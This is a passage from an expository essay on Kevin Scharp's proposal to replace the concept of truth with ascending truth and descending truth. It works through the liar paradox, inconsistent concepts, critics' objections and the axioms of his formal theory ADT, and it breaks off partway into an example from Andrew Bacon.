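# Scharp's proposal to replace truth with ascending truth and descending truth

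## What is the liar paradox, and what does Scharp propose to do about it?

The liar paradox is an argument that reaches a contradiction from a sentence that denies its own truth, such as "This sentence is not true". If the sentence is true, then what it states holds, so it is not true. If it is not true, that is exactly what it states, so it is true. Scharp's 2010 draft of *Replacing Truth* traces the argument to ancient Greece, with one version from Epimenides, around 600 BCE, and the most common wording from Eubulides, around 300 BCE.

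Some philosophers hold that the liar sentence is meaningless, others that it is neither true nor false, and others that it is both. Still others revise the rules of logic. In *Replacing Truth* (2013), Kevin Scharp instead blames the concept of truth itself. He argues that the concept is useful but has a built-in defect, and that people who study meaning should replace it in their theories with two concepts that lack the defect, which he calls ascending truth and descending truth.

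### The contradiction, line by line

The argument rests on two principles that look too trivial to dispute. Write ⟨p⟩ for the name of the sentence p.

- **T-In** (from a sentence to its truth): if p, then ⟨p⟩ is true.
- **T-Out** (from its truth back to the sentence): if ⟨p⟩ is true, then p.

An instance of T-In is "If snow is white, then 'snow is white' is true". It would be very strange to assert a sentence and add that it is not true, or to call a sentence true and then deny it. A third principle, which Scharp's draft labels Sub, is that if a sentence is true under one name, it is true under all its names.

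Now let λ be a name for the sentence "λ is not true".

1. λ is the sentence ⟨λ is not true⟩. (By the choice of name.)
2. Suppose that λ is true. (Assumption.)
3. Then ⟨λ is not true⟩ is true. (Sub, from 1 and 2.)
4. So λ is not true. (T-Out, from 3.)
5. The supposition in line 2 has led to its own denial, so it fails: λ is not true. (Classical logic: reductio ad absurdum, the rule that rejects an assumption when it leads to a contradiction.)
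6. So ⟨λ is not true⟩ is true. (T-In, from 5.)
7. So λ is true. (Sub, from 1 and 6.)
8. λ is true and λ is not true. (Classical logic: joining 5 and 7.)

The derivation uses T-Out once, at line 4, and T-In once, at line 6, each time with modus ponens (the rule that lets one infer q from "if p then q" and p). Line 5 rests on no remaining assumption and is, word for word, the sentence λ. The derivation has therefore proved λ by line 5, and it follows by T-In that λ is true.

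The draft's argument is slightly longer. It uses the older wording, "(1) is false", and derives that the sentence is true if and only if it is false. It then splits that result into cases using the law of excluded middle, the principle that every claim either holds or does not. The published book, *Replacing Truth*, suggests that the argument needs this law, but Stephen Read objects in his review that it does not. Line 5 uses a form of reductio accepted even by intuitionists, logicians who reject excluded middle, so the argument still works without that law. The change of wording also matters, because one can reply to "This sentence is false" that some sentences are neither true nor false, whereas "not true" already covers that case.

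Negation is not essential to this kind of paradox either. Curry's paradox, named after the logician Haskell Curry, uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, then 0 = 1". Suppose the sentence is true. By T-Out, if it is true, then 0 = 1. Since we supposed it true, 0 = 1. This reasoning proves the conditional "if the sentence is true, then 0 = 1". But that conditional is the sentence itself, so by T-In the sentence is true, and 0 = 1 follows without any supposition. Any other absurdity would work in place of "0 = 1".

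One cannot always tell from a sentence alone whether it is paradoxical. Scharp imagines a projector that shows only "The sentence on the blackboard is false". If the only sentence on the blackboard is "The sentence on the overhead projector is true", both sentences are paradoxical. If the blackboard sentence were instead "Snow is white", neither would be.

### What the word "true" is for

Some uses of "true" are indispensable, so we cannot respond to the paradox simply by dropping the word. Often it does seem unnecessary, as when a speaker says "'Snow is white' is true" but could have just said "Snow is white". Scharp calls such uses lazy. But someone who missed yesterday's lecture and trusts the lecturer can say "Everything she said in the lecture is true", which commits them to claims whose content and number they do not know. Similarly, someone who accepts Peano arithmetic, the standard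 theory of the whole numbers, cannot assert its axioms one at a time, because there are infinitely many, but can say that all of them are true. In these cases "true" is a device of endorsement, because it lets a speaker commit to a claim without repeating it.

The word "true" also makes certain generalisations possible. Suppose someone wants to say that a rational agent should believe that snow is white only if snow is white, that grass is green only if grass is green, and so on for every claim. Words such as "all" and "everything" range over things and do not stand in for whole sentences, so English speakers use "true" to say that a rational agent should believe a proposition only if it is true.

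A predicate that only expressed endorsement could not do this second job. Scharp's draft shows this with an invented predicate, "endo", which means "is a sentence that expresses a proposition I endorse". A speaker can use "endo" to endorse a whole lecture. But "a rational agent should believe a proposition only if it is endo" implies something only about the speaker's endorsements, not about grass or snow. "True" can do the job because T-Out lets us infer that grass is green from the truth of "grass is green".

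T-In is needed for the opposite inference, from a claim to its truth. Scharp quotes an example from Hartry Field, a philosopher of logic, about a report on the 2004 American election. A person who has forgotten the details says "If everything the report says is true, the election was stolen". A listener who accepts each claim in the report should be able to conclude that the election was stolen, but must first use T-In to infer that the claims are true. The two principles that generate the liar paradox are therefore also the ones that make the word "true" useful.

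Linguists and philosophers of language also use truth in truth-conditional semantics, which explains the meaning of a sentence by the conditions under which it is true. They try to work out those conditions for every sentence of a language from the meanings of its words and the way they combine. For "Snow is white", the theory gives the harmless result that the sentence is true if and only if snow is white. But because English contains the word "true", it also contains the liar sentence λ, and the theory implies that λ is true if and only if λ is not true. This is a contradiction in classical logic, so the theory of English is inconsistent.

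Scharp's draft goes further and claims that researchers on language and thought already avoid truth "like the plague". That seems overstated, since the same draft counts the truth-conditional account of meaning among the most influential. A linguist can also leave liar sentences out of the fragment of English under study. The complaint does have force against a theory meant to cover the whole of a language as rich as English. Scharp (2018), in *Replies to Bacon, Eklund, and Greenough on Replacing Truth*, gives the semantics of such languages as his example of a purpose for which truth needs replacing.

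### Inconsistent concepts

Scharp's diagnosis depends on the idea of a constitutive principle. A principle is constitutive of a concept if, when someone denies it, we have reason to think that they mean something else by the word. An inconsistent concept, in his sense, has some false constitutive principles, so a person who uses it correctly can be led into contradiction. Ripley (2014), in a review also titled *Replacing Truth*, reports that the book defines an inconsistent concept as one whose constitutive principles jointly have some false consequences. Scharp holds that T-In and T-Out are constitutive of truth, a claim that needs its own defence.

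His simplest illustration is the invented word "rable", which has two rules:

- "rable" applies to x if x is a table;
- "rable" disapplies to x if x is a red thing.

"Disapplies" is Scharp's opposite of "applies". A brown table is a rable and a red shirt is not. A red table is a rable, because it is a table, and is not a rable, because it is red. The rules clash only because the world contains red tables; they do not contradict each other by themselves. They can also be used in a mock proof that there are no red tables. Suppose there is one. Then it both is and is not a rable, which is impossible, so there are no red tables. This reasoning has the same shape as lines 2 to 5 above, and its conclusion is obviously false.

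Defining a rable as a table that is not red would give a consistent concept, but a different one, because under the original rule every table is a rable, whatever its colour.

Inconsistent concepts are easy to confuse with unsatisfiable ones, and Scharp complains that even some philosophers on his side of the debate do so. "Round square" (the draft uses "squircle") is an unsatisfiable concept. No object could be a round square, but people can use the concept without contradicting themselves by applying it to nothing. Deigan (2022), in *Bad Concepts, Bilateral Contents*, credits the logician Gottlob Frege with observing that such empty concepts are legitimate. We need the concept of a round square to believe, correctly, that there are none.

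No such policy works for "true". If we never apply the word, we break T-In, since snow is white and we would be refusing to call "snow is white" true. If we apply it to everything, we break T-Out. A more selective policy still has to deal with λ. If we call λ true, T-Out requires us to deny that it is true, and if we deny that it is true, T-In requires us to call it true. The fault lies in the rules for using the word, so discovering which sentences are true would not remove it. Truth is in a worse position than "rable", because the rules for "rable" clash only once someone paints a table red, whereas a sentence that refers to itself is enough to make the rules for "true" clash.

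Not everyone accepts that there are inconsistent concepts. Scharp explains them by rules of use, which suits inferentialists, who think such rules fix what words mean. Deigan reports that the philosopher Herman Cappelen therefore concluded that the account is useless to anyone who rejects inferentialism. Deigan replies that one needs only a meaning with two sides, one for the facts that would make a sentence true and another for the facts that would make it false. If a single situation can supply both sorts of facts, a word like "rable" can have a meaning without any appeal to rules of use.

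Deigan himself points out that, even after this rescue, the red table might really be both a rable and not a rable, in which case the concept has no defect. Dialetheists, who believe that some contradictions are true, take this view of the liar. Scharp answers in Grossi's *Interview with Kevin Scharp* (2018) that he and the dialetheists agree about which principles give "true" its meaning. They infer that those principles must be true, but he thinks a principle can fix a word's meaning and still be false.

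### The proposal

People who find that one of their concepts is inconsistent might keep it and neither apply it nor deny it in the troublesome cases. Scharp accepts this only as a stopgap, because it requires us to know which cases are troublesome, and a speaker might have to find out a lot to know that, as the projector and blackboard examples show. Replacing a concept is worth the effort when the concept is defective, it is useful, and its defect interferes with one of its uses. "Rable" isn't useful, so we can forget it. Scharp thinks truth meets all three conditions.

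He therefore proposes two successors, each of which keeps one of the two principles. Descending truth, written D⟨p⟩, is the stricter. It keeps T-Out (if D⟨p⟩, then p) and drops T-In. Ascending truth, written A⟨p⟩, is the more lenient. It keeps T-In (if p, then A⟨p⟩) and drops T-Out. The derivation above stops at line 6 if "descending true" replaces "true" throughout, and at line 4 if "ascending true" does. Dropping one principle does not guarantee consistency, since the logician Richard Montague proved that T-Out leads to contradiction when combined with certain other plausible principles, so Scharp has to choose the axioms of the full theory with care. The two successors agree on nearly every sentence but differ on sentences like the liar. Ripley points out that neither is a kind of truth, despite their names.

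Scharp models his proposal on a change in physics. In Newton's mechanics, an object's mass equals its momentum divided by its velocity and is the same in every frame of reference. Relativity showed that no quantity has both features. Physicists came to distinguish relativistic mass, which equals momentum divided by velocity, from proper mass, which is the same in every frame. At low speeds the difference is negligible, and people still talk simply of mass.

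Scharp wants "true" to survive in the same way. He does not ask anyone to give up the word in ordinary conversation, where the risk of paradox is tiny, and he expects only those who try to explain thought and language to notice the change. Semantics would state the conditions under which each sentence is ascending true and those under which it is descending true. In the interview with Grossi, he concedes that it is difficult to show that this can replace the old theory. He argues that the new theory gives the same results as the old one in all normal cases and differs only where the old one fails.

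Read notes that philosophers usually credit this diagnosis to a 1979 paper by Charles Chihara, though Chihara himself suggested that it came from Alfred Tarski, the logician who argued in the 1930s that a language is inconsistent if it can be used to discuss the truth of its own sentences. Matti Eklund, Kirk Ludwig, Douglas Patterson and Jody Azzouni later took up versions of the view. Read observes that Scharp is unusual among them in recommending that we replace the concept of truth.

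Scharp had already made that recommendation in his doctoral dissertation at Pittsburgh, *Truth and Aletheic Paradox* (Scharp, 2005). There he treated inconsistent concepts as confused ones, whose users take two or more distinct things for one, and he proposed a larger team of replacements, including weak truth, strong truth and dual truth. Two papers followed in 2007, "Aletheic Vengeance" and an article also titled "Replacing Truth". The draft of September 2010 contains both ascending and descending truth and a formal theory of them. The book appeared in 2013, and an article from the same year, *Truth, the liar, and relativism*, presented the pair more briefly. In *Conceptual Engineering for Truth* (2021), Scharp still recommends ascending and descending truth, but he now allows that some other team of concepts might replace truth, and he puts more emphasis on surveying the candidates systematically.

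## Why blame the concept of truth and not logic?

The derivation of the contradiction uses T-In, T-Out and rules of logic. Anyone who refuses to accept the contradiction has to reject at least one of these. Most philosophers who write about the liar restrict one of the truth principles or weaken the logic, and then maintain that the concept of truth is consistent. To answer them, Scharp has to show that T-In and T-Out belong to the meaning of "true" even if they are not both true, and that these principles are at fault and not the logic.

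### What makes a principle constitutive

Scharp's main evidence is an imagined conversation in which someone says that a sentence is true and then asserts its negation. In a passage from his 2013 book that Eklund quotes in *Inconsistency and Replacement*, Scharp says we might wonder whether we had heard correctly, and would at least ask whether the speaker means what we mean by "true". He also argues that we count endorsing and generalising, which depend on T-In and T-Out, as part of what "true" is for.

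It is harder to say what attitude a person who has a concept must take toward its constitutive principles. Someone can have an inconsistent concept without believing its principles. Physicists still understand Newton's concept of mass, though none of them believes that a single quantity has both of the features Newton gave it. In the 2010 draft, Scharp also considers weaker answers. Eklund had proposed that someone who has a concept need only be disposed to accept its principles. Scharp imagines Otto, who learns the word "rable", notices that its rules clash, and rids himself of any inclination to accept them. Eklund's proposal implies that Otto no longer has the concept, which seems wrong. Another suggestion is that the principles still seem true even to people who reject them, as the lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to people who know they are equal. Scharp answers that Newton's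 principles about mass seem to him only approximately true, and only at low speeds.

His own answer in 2013 was entitlement, a notion he took from the philosopher Tyler Burge. People entitled to a claim may rely on it without evidence, and without being able to explain what justifies them, as long as they have no reason to doubt it. Someone who discovers that a concept is inconsistent has a reason to doubt its principles. Scharp calls this person "quasi-entitled" to those principles, meaning that the person would be entitled to them if there were no evidence against them. He can therefore have the concept of truth and still deny that T-In and T-Out always hold. Constitutive principles in this sense need not be true. Read quotes the book's explanation that we can give a word a meaning by stipulating it, but that doing so cannot make the principles true.

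Eklund doubts that the imagined conversation shows what Scharp needs. "There are trees" is hardly part of the meaning of "tree". Yet if someone denied it, along with many other obvious truths about trees, we would suspect that they meant something else by the word, because that would be more charitable than crediting them with so many absurd beliefs. So T-In and T-Out may be merely obvious. Scharp could answer that being constitutive is a matter of degree and that "there are trees" is slightly constitutive. Eklund thinks this would make the view uninteresting. W. V. Quine, who was sceptical of any sharp line between truths of meaning and truths of fact, already held that some beliefs lie closer to the core of our thinking than others, and it is not very striking that some core beliefs conflict.

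Eklund also asks where the entitlement comes from. Scharp traced it to the abilities a person gains in acquiring a concept, but Eklund finds no adequate explanation of how being able to use a word gives someone a right to believe a principle. He also notes that the evidence from conversation concerns what people accept, while the official definition concerns what they are entitled to accept.

In his 2018 replies, Scharp admits that the book's discussion was "obscure at best" and rebuilds the account. He now thinks it was a mistake to define constitutive principles through what it takes to have a concept. He starts instead from "meaning reflection", which happens when people in a conversation leave their topic to ask whether they all mean the same thing by a word. A principle is constitutive of a word for a given person if a denial of the principle would prompt meaning reflection in that person.

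The reaction can be strong or weak. If someone in the Amazon jungle says that there is a penguin outside, listeners may wonder about the word "penguin", but the speaker can easily reassure them. A speaker who asserts a contradiction must do far more to reassure them. The degree to which a principle is constitutive is the amount of extra work a speaker must do before others accept that they have made the claim at all. Scharp sets a threshold and collects, for each word, the principles that score above it. Two words express the same concept if their collections are identical. Collections vary between speakers, but the need to communicate keeps them similar.

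Scharp uses this account to distinguish constitutive principles from obvious ones. A biologist may find evolution obvious without supposing that a creationist means something else by "dog". It is not at all obvious that the Earth is roughly a sphere, yet if someone denies it, we wonder what they mean by "Earth". A constitutive principle can also be false, whereas it would be odd to call a claim obvious but false. Scharp stays neutral on the source of these entitlements, though he is tempted by the idea that speakers create them by treating one another as having them.

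This answers Eklund only in part. A flat denial that there are trees would surely set off meaning reflection, so on the new test "there are trees" is constitutive of "tree" after all. Similarly, the example of the Earth makes an astronomical discovery a constitutive principle of a word. Calling T-In constitutive is therefore a weaker claim than it first appeared. The claim is also easier to check, because it predicts how listeners will react, and Scharp reported in 2018 that tests were under way. The prediction about "true" is plausible, since a speaker who called sentences true and then denied them without explanation would puzzle almost anyone.

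### The argument from the liar

With the constitutive principles in place, Scharp can offer what he calls the obvious argument:

1. T-In and T-Out are constitutive of truth.
2. The liar sentence is meaningful, and valid reasoning leads from it, with T-In and T-Out, to a contradiction.
3. No contradiction is true.
4. So T-In and T-Out are not both true.
5. So truth has a false constitutive principle, which makes it an inconsistent concept.

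Scharp describes the harm in terms of what speakers have to defend. Anyone who has the concept of truth may assume T-In and T-Out without argument. The liar paradox lets them reason from these principles to a contradiction, which is about the hardest kind of claim to get others to accept.

The argument is only as good as the claim that the reasoning is valid, and here Scharp's own theory makes trouble for him. As Ripley points out, Scharp thinks that rules of logic are constitutive too. Two of them concern "if". One is modus ponens. The other is conditional proof, which lets us conclude "if p then q" once we have derived q from the supposition that p. Two more concern validity, the relation between premises and what follows from them:

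- **Contraction:** if a conclusion follows from a premise used twice, it follows from that premise used once.
- **Transitivity:** if one claim follows from a second, and the second from a third, then the first follows from the third.

A logical system that can describe its own sentences cannot keep all four rules together with T-In and T-Out unless it is trivial, meaning that every sentence is provable in it. So at least one of the concepts "if", validity and truth has a false constitutive principle, but the account of constitutive principles does not determine which. Eklund notes that a more cautious theorist could conclude only that the whole system of concepts is inconsistent.

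Scharp blames truth rather than logic because a change of logic is "language-wide". If we gave up modus ponens because of the liar, arguments about tax law or bridge design that never mention truth would stop being valid. Restricting T-In or T-Out affects only sentences that contain "true". He thinks a case for a new logic should rest on something other than a wish to accommodate one troublesome concept.

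### The argument from generalisation

In the draft Scharp makes the cost to logic into a separate argument, which starts from the use of "true" to generalise:

1. If truth is a consistent concept and a device of generalisation, then we can always swap a sentence p for "⟨p⟩ is true", and the reverse, without changing whether the larger sentence is true. (Quotations and reports of belief are exceptions.)
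2. Truth is a device of generalisation.
3. If we can always make the swap, then we must reject either conditional proof or the transitivity of validity.
4. We should accept both conditional proof and transitivity.
5. So truth is an inconsistent concept.

The swap takes us from the general claim about what a rational agent should believe to its instance about grass. The third premise comes from paradoxes such as Curry's, where free swapping and the usual rules for "if" are enough to prove that 0 = 1.

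Scharp expects opponents to reject the fourth premise, and says that his real point is how much reasoning we would have to give up to have a consistent concept of truth. Philosophers who have already weakened their logic will not be alarmed, since they have accepted that loss. Those who keep classical logic can instead deny the first premise and hold that generalising requires the swap only for ordinary sentences, not for liar sentences. The argument therefore works best against someone who wants both classical logic and unlimited swapping, and the liar paradox is already a problem for that person.

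This argument may not have been published in this form. According to Ripley, the book's further arguments all rely on revenge paradoxes, which are new paradoxes built from the notions used to solve an old one, or from notions the solution cannot express. The argument's central step does appear in the book's discussion of non-classical logics.

### The argument to the best explanation

Revenge supplies the material for an argument that Eklund himself favours in outline. In the 2013 version it has two premises and a cautious conclusion:

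1. If we assume that truth is an inconsistent concept, we can explain why the liar and its relatives arise and why revenge paradoxes follow the attempts to solve them.
2. This explanation is better than any other.
3. So truth is probably an inconsistent concept.

Scharp compares his explanation with two others. Michael Glanzberg traces the paradoxes to quantifiers, words like "all" and "some". He argues that the range of propositions they cover depends on context and that there is no largest range, so no one can speak of truth without restriction. In the draft, Scharp objects that we would then have a concept of truth that we could never use. Hartry Field gives up the law of excluded middle for sentences like the liar. He blames the paradoxes that remain on other notions, such as being determinately true in every reasonable sense, which he thinks only appear intelligible.

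Scharp argues against Field that truth is at fault because it is the one concept involved in all the revenge paradoxes, "present at every crime scene". One paradox combines truth with a certain kind of negation, another with a conditional, and another with a notion of determinateness. Field has to find fault with each of these other concepts, while Scharp finds fault only with truth. Scharp adds that a language containing any of the other concepts avoids the paradoxes as long as it has no word for truth. He concedes that a language with a word for truth also avoids them if it lacks the other concepts.

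Blaming one concept is certainly simpler than blaming a dozen. But finding truth in every paradox proves less than Scharp suggests, because he collected paradoxes about truth. Eklund separately objects that much of Scharp's discussion defends the claim that truth is to blame, which someone could accept while rejecting the idea of constitutive principles altogether. Such a person would say only that we have a mistaken view of what truth is.

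### Ripley's case against validity

Ripley applies the same test to a larger collection of paradoxes, including some that do not involve truth. One is Russell's paradox, about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it is not. Another is a version of Curry's paradox about validity, whose key sentence can be put as "The argument from this sentence to '0 = 1' is valid". Curry's paradox does not use negation, and the liar does not use "if", unless negation counts as a disguised conditional. According to Ripley, only contraction and transitivity appear in every case. Scharp himself counts both as constitutive of validity, so Ripley concludes that validity is the better candidate for blame.

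The original Curry proof uses both contraction and transitivity. It twice uses the supposition that the sentence is true, first to obtain the conditional and then to apply modus ponens to it. Contraction lets us count the two uses as one, so 0 = 1 follows from the sentence's truth. Transitivity then combines this result with the proof that the sentence is true to derive 0 = 1.

Scharp's complaint about language-wide change has little force against logics without transitivity. Ripley has developed logics of this kind that keep every classically valid argument, including those about taxes and bridges, keep T-In and T-Out in full, and still do not allow us to prove everything. We lose the general guarantee that chaining two valid arguments together gives a third valid argument. Read reports that Scharp dismisses such theories in his book as "baffling", and objects that Scharp does not look closely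 at why anyone would hold them. That criticism is fair, because Scharp's reason for leaving logic alone applies least to these theories.

Scharp could reply that the paradoxes do not have a single source. Most mathematicians responded to Russell's paradox by changing the principles about which sets exist and keeping classical logic, which is the kind of repair he wants for truth. Ripley admits that it is contentious to group all these paradoxes together. But if Scharp treats them separately, he needs further repairs for sets and for the word "valid", each much like the one for truth. Ripley objects that this misses what the paradoxes have in common. It is a matter of judgement whether this objection outweighs losing the guarantee that valid arguments can be chained together, and Scharp's theory of constitutive principles does not help to settle it.

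### Priest's alternative

Graham Priest, the best-known defender of dialetheism, rejects the premise that no contradiction is true. In *Doubt Truth to Be a Liar*, a review of Priest's 2006 book of the same title, Field explains that dialetheism is central to Priest's discussion of truth, negation, rationality and logic. Priest reviewed Scharp's book for the journal *Mind* in *Replacing Truth, by Kevin Scharp* (2016). In an extract that booksellers reprint, he credits Scharp with a new view of a problem about 2,500 years old.

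For a dialetheist, the liar derivation proves that λ is both true and not true. T-In and T-Out hold without exception, so "true" keeps all its uses and needs no successors. The dialetheist must instead change logic to block the classical inference from a contradiction to every sentence. This means accepting that some familiar arguments are not always valid, such as the one from "p or q" and "not p" to q. If p is both true and not true, both premises can hold while q is false.

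Because of Curry's paradox, the dialetheist also has to weaken the rules for "if" or for validity. The paradox's proof reaches 0 = 1 without passing through a contradiction, so tolerating contradictions does not block it. Scharp argues in the draft that any theory that always allows swapping p and "⟨p⟩ is true" must give up either conditional proof or transitivity.

The objection about language-wide change applies more clearly here, because people reason from "p or q" and "not p" to "q" every day on subjects that have nothing to do with truth. A dialetheist can answer that such arguments remain reliable wherever the subject matter is consistent, which is nearly everywhere. Scharp cannot easily dismiss this answer, because he recommends that people keep using "true" wherever the risk of paradox is negligible.

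Scharp cannot rule out dialetheism as a misuse of words. In his 2018 account, he holds that a speaker with good enough reasons can in principle get any claim accepted as meant, even "not all vixens are vixens", and dialetheists give extensive reasons for their view. The disagreement is over whether it is worse to accept some contradictions and revise logic, or to accept that some instances of T-In and T-Out are false. Most philosophers would find the contradictions harder to accept, which favours Scharp, but they had that preference before he offered any theory of concepts.

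### The argument from meaning

Scharp has one more argument, which draws on truth-conditional semantics. Eklund gives the version in the book:

1. If truth is a consistent concept, then there are meaningful sentences that truth-conditional semantics cannot treat.
2. If there are such sentences, then truth-conditional semantics is unacceptable.
3. Truth-conditional semantics is acceptable.
4. So truth is an inconsistent concept.

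The opening premise rests on Scharp's view of solutions to the liar paradox. A semantic theory that covers the word "true" must include such a solution. Scharp holds that every solution on which truth is consistent runs into revenge paradoxes, and that its defenders avoid these by saying that the solution does not apply to the languages where they arise. Any semantic theory that includes the solution must then exclude the same languages. For the third premise, he relies on linguistics, where the approach is widespread and successful.

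Eklund replies with a dilemma. Strictly truth-conditional semantics uses the ordinary concept of truth, while roughly truth-conditional semantics may use something similar, such as Scharp's two successors. If the argument is about the strict kind, Scharp must reject the third premise, because he thinks semantics should stop using the ordinary concept. If it is about the rough kind, the first premise loses its support, because the consistency of the ordinary concept has no bearing on whether a theory that uses other concepts can cover every sentence.

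Scharp concedes that he meant the strict kind throughout and that he does not accept the third premise himself. He still thinks the argument is good, because he addresses it to people who believe that truth is consistent, and they ought to accept the premises. He compares himself to an intuitionist who uses a classical proof to criticise a classical logician. The intuitionist rejects that form of proof, but the criticism is legitimate because the logician accepts it. Scharp argues that someone who thinks truth is consistent both should and should not accept truth-conditional semantics, which is absurd.

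Scharp still values the theory after replacing its central concept, so one might ask why his opponents cannot accept it with a restriction. He compares the restricted theory to a version of Newton's mechanics that gives no figure for the orbit of Mercury. Newton's own figure is slightly wrong, but a mechanics that omitted Mercury would not even count as an attempt at a general theory. Scharp also thinks the restriction needed to avoid paradox would be enormous, because almost any ordinary remark about truth could turn out paradoxical in unlucky circumstances, as in the projector example.

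Even so, an internal critique shows that an opponent's beliefs conflict, but it doesn't show which of them to give up. A linguist who accepts the critique could decide that truth-conditional semantics is an excellent approximation that fails for a few strange sentences. This is close to Scharp's own opinion of the theory, and the linguist can hold it without concluding that truth is an inconsistent concept.

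### Agreeing with Scharp without constitutive principles

In his most general objection, Eklund questions what talk of constitutive principles contributes. He imagines a theorist who agrees with Scharp about exactly which principles are true, including which instances of T-In and T-Out fail, but who rejects constitutive principles and thinks only that some beliefs are more central than others. Scharp argues for his view by criticizing other solutions to the liar and showing that they suffer from revenge. These arguments don't count against her view, because she and Scharp give the same account of what is true.

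Scharp answers that this theorist could add "ascending true" and "descending true" to the language, but they would just be new terms that behave rather like "true" and cause no paradox. Adding them would not address the liar, which is a paradox about "true". Scharp's new terms do address it because he also claims that truth is inconsistent. He adds that she would have no grounds for his account of the ordinary word "true", on which whether a sentence counts as true can depend on who is assessing it. The usual linguistic evidence points against that account, since speakers do not normally think that both sides in a dispute about what is true may be right.

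The reply underrates the theorist. She agrees with Scharp about which instances of T-In and T-Out are false, so she can already say where the liar derivation goes wrong. She seems to lack an explanation of why the false instances are so hard to give up, but she can say that T-In and T-Out are obvious or are core beliefs. The dispute is then again about whether calling them "constitutive" explains anything that calling them "obvious" does not.

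She can also argue for replacement without any diagnosis. Eklund points out that people often replace ordinary concepts for theoretical purposes even when those concepts are consistent. If two predicates serve the purposes of "true" better than one, that is reason enough to adopt them. Scharp accepts that his main claims are independent: that truth is inconsistent, that it is responsible for the paradoxes, and that we should replace it for certain purposes. A reader who finds none of the four arguments persuasive could therefore still have good reason to adopt ascending truth and descending truth, provided that the two concepts are consistent and serve those purposes.

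## How do ascending truth and descending truth work?

Scharp introduces ascending truth and descending truth through the axioms of a formal theory, ADT, which specify how the two predicates behave. He is not confident that anyone can define the two concepts in simpler terms. He claims only that any adequate theory of them will include ADT.

Scharp thinks that no single concept could replace truth. A replacement that kept both T-In and T-Out would be inconsistent in classical logic, and one that lacked either could not do everything that truth does. The logician Vann McGee suggested two successors in 1991, a vague concept of truth and a concept of definite truth, but his truth predicate violates both T-In and T-Out. Scharp instead gives one principle to each successor. The name "ascending" alludes to Quine's "semantic ascent", the move from talking about snow to talking about the sentence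 "snow is white".

### The axioms of ADT

Below, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", → means "if ... then" and ↔ means "if and only if". S⟨p⟩ means that the sentence p is safe. The axioms come from the 2010 draft, and *Truth, Modality, and Paradox* (Elohim 2014) gives essentially the same list from the published book.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | D⟨p⟩ → p | Whatever is descending true holds (T-Out). |
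| D2 | D⟨¬p⟩ → ¬D⟨p⟩ | A sentence and its negation are never both descending true. |
| D3 | D⟨p ∧ q⟩ → D⟨p⟩ ∧ D⟨q⟩ | If "p and q" is descending true, so is each part. |
| D4 | D⟨p⟩ ∨ D⟨q⟩ → D⟨p ∨ q⟩ | If either part is descending true, so is "p or q". |
| D5 | D⟨p⟩, for every logical truth p | Logical truths are descending true. |
| D6 | D⟨p⟩, for every theorem p of Peano arithmetic | Theorems of arithmetic are descending true. |
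| D7 | D⟨p⟩, for every instance p of the other axioms | The theory's own axioms are descending true. |
| A1 | p → A⟨p⟩ | Whatever holds is ascending true (T-In). |
| A2 | ¬A⟨p⟩ → A⟨¬p⟩ | At least one of a sentence and its negation is ascending true. |
| A3 | A⟨p⟩ ∨ A⟨q⟩ → A⟨p ∨ q⟩ | If either part is ascending true, so is "p or q". |
| A4 | A⟨p ∧ q⟩ → A⟨p⟩ ∧ A⟨q⟩ | If "p and q" is ascending true, so is each part. |
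| A5 | ¬A⟨p⟩, for every logical falsehood p | Logical falsehoods are not ascending true. |
| A6 | ¬A⟨p⟩, if p negates an axiom of Peano arithmetic | Denials of the axioms of arithmetic are not ascending true. |
| M1 | D⟨p⟩ ↔ ¬A⟨¬p⟩ | A sentence is descending true exactly when its negation is not ascending true. |
| M2 | S⟨p⟩ ↔ D⟨p⟩ ∨ ¬A⟨p⟩ | A sentence is safe exactly when it is descending true or not ascending true. |
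| M3 | p ∧ S⟨p⟩ → D⟨p⟩ | T-In holds for descending truth when p is safe. |
| M4 | A⟨p⟩ ∧ S⟨p⟩ → p | T-Out holds for ascending truth when p is safe. |
| E1–E3 | If a = b, swapping "a" for "b" inside a sentence changes none of D, A and S | Status does not depend on which name of a thing a sentence contains. |

M1 makes the two concepts duals, like necessity and possibility, where a claim is necessary exactly when its negation is not possible. Scharp also states a companion form, A⟨p⟩ ↔ ¬D⟨¬p⟩, on which a sentence is ascending true exactly when its negation is not descending true. He thanks the logician Dana Scott for impressing on him the importance of duality.

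Several axioms follow from others. Given M1, T-Out for descending truth (D1) follows from T-In for ascending truth (A1). If p does not hold, then ¬p holds, so ¬p is ascending true by A1, and p is not descending true by M1. So only what holds can be descending true. D2 follows from D1, because a sentence and its negation cannot both hold. M3 and M4 follow from the account of safety in M2 together with A1 and D1.

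Axioms D5, D6 and D7 supply examples. Scharp includes arithmetic because he does not want to avoid the liar paradox by banning self-reference, and coding sentences as numbers lets a language refer to its own sentences. D7 ensures that the axioms meet the stricter of the two standards.

### The three statuses

In ADT, every descending true sentence is also ascending true. If a sentence is descending true, it holds, by D1, and if it holds, it is ascending true, by A1. This rules out one of the four combinations that two predicates would ordinarily allow.

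| Status of p | D⟨p⟩ | A⟨p⟩ | Does p hold? | Status of ¬p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and descending true | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not ascending true |
| Unsafe | No | Yes | The status does not settle it | Unsafe |
| Safe and not ascending true | No | No | No | Descending true |

M1 and its companion give the last column. For example, if p is unsafe, then p is not descending true, so ¬p is ascending true. p is also ascending true, so ¬p is not descending true. Therefore ¬p is unsafe too.

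"Snow is white" contains no word such as "true" or "refers", and Scharp treats every such sentence as safe. Since snow is white, M3 implies that the sentence is descending true, and it is therefore ascending true. "Snow is green" is also safe. If it were ascending true, M4 would imply that snow is green, so it is not ascending true, and hence not descending true. For any safe sentence, D⟨p⟩, p and A⟨p⟩ are equivalent, so each successor behaves exactly as people expected truth to. Scharp also uses safety to decide when we may keep using "true", since the word is harmless when applied to safe sentences.

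The axioms do not imply that "snow is white" is safe. They do imply that logical truths, arithmetical theorems and other axioms are descending true, so it may be unclear how descending truth differs from being provable in mathematics. Scharp answers in the draft that the safety of ordinary sentences is a condition on how we apply ADT to a language. He could have made it an axiom, but the theory would have been more complicated.

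In his 2018 replies, Scharp says that the book stipulates more generally that all grounded sentences are safe. The logician Saul Kripke called a sentence grounded if its truth value ultimately depends on sentences that do not contain "true". "'Snow is white' is true" is grounded in the colour of snow, while nothing outside the liar sentence settles whether that sentence is true.

The stipulation helps with an example from the philosopher Andrew Bacon, who discussed the book in the same exchange. Let L* be the sentence "L* is not true, or snow is white but 'snow is white' is not true". Now consider two claims that look equally innocent:

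- "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.
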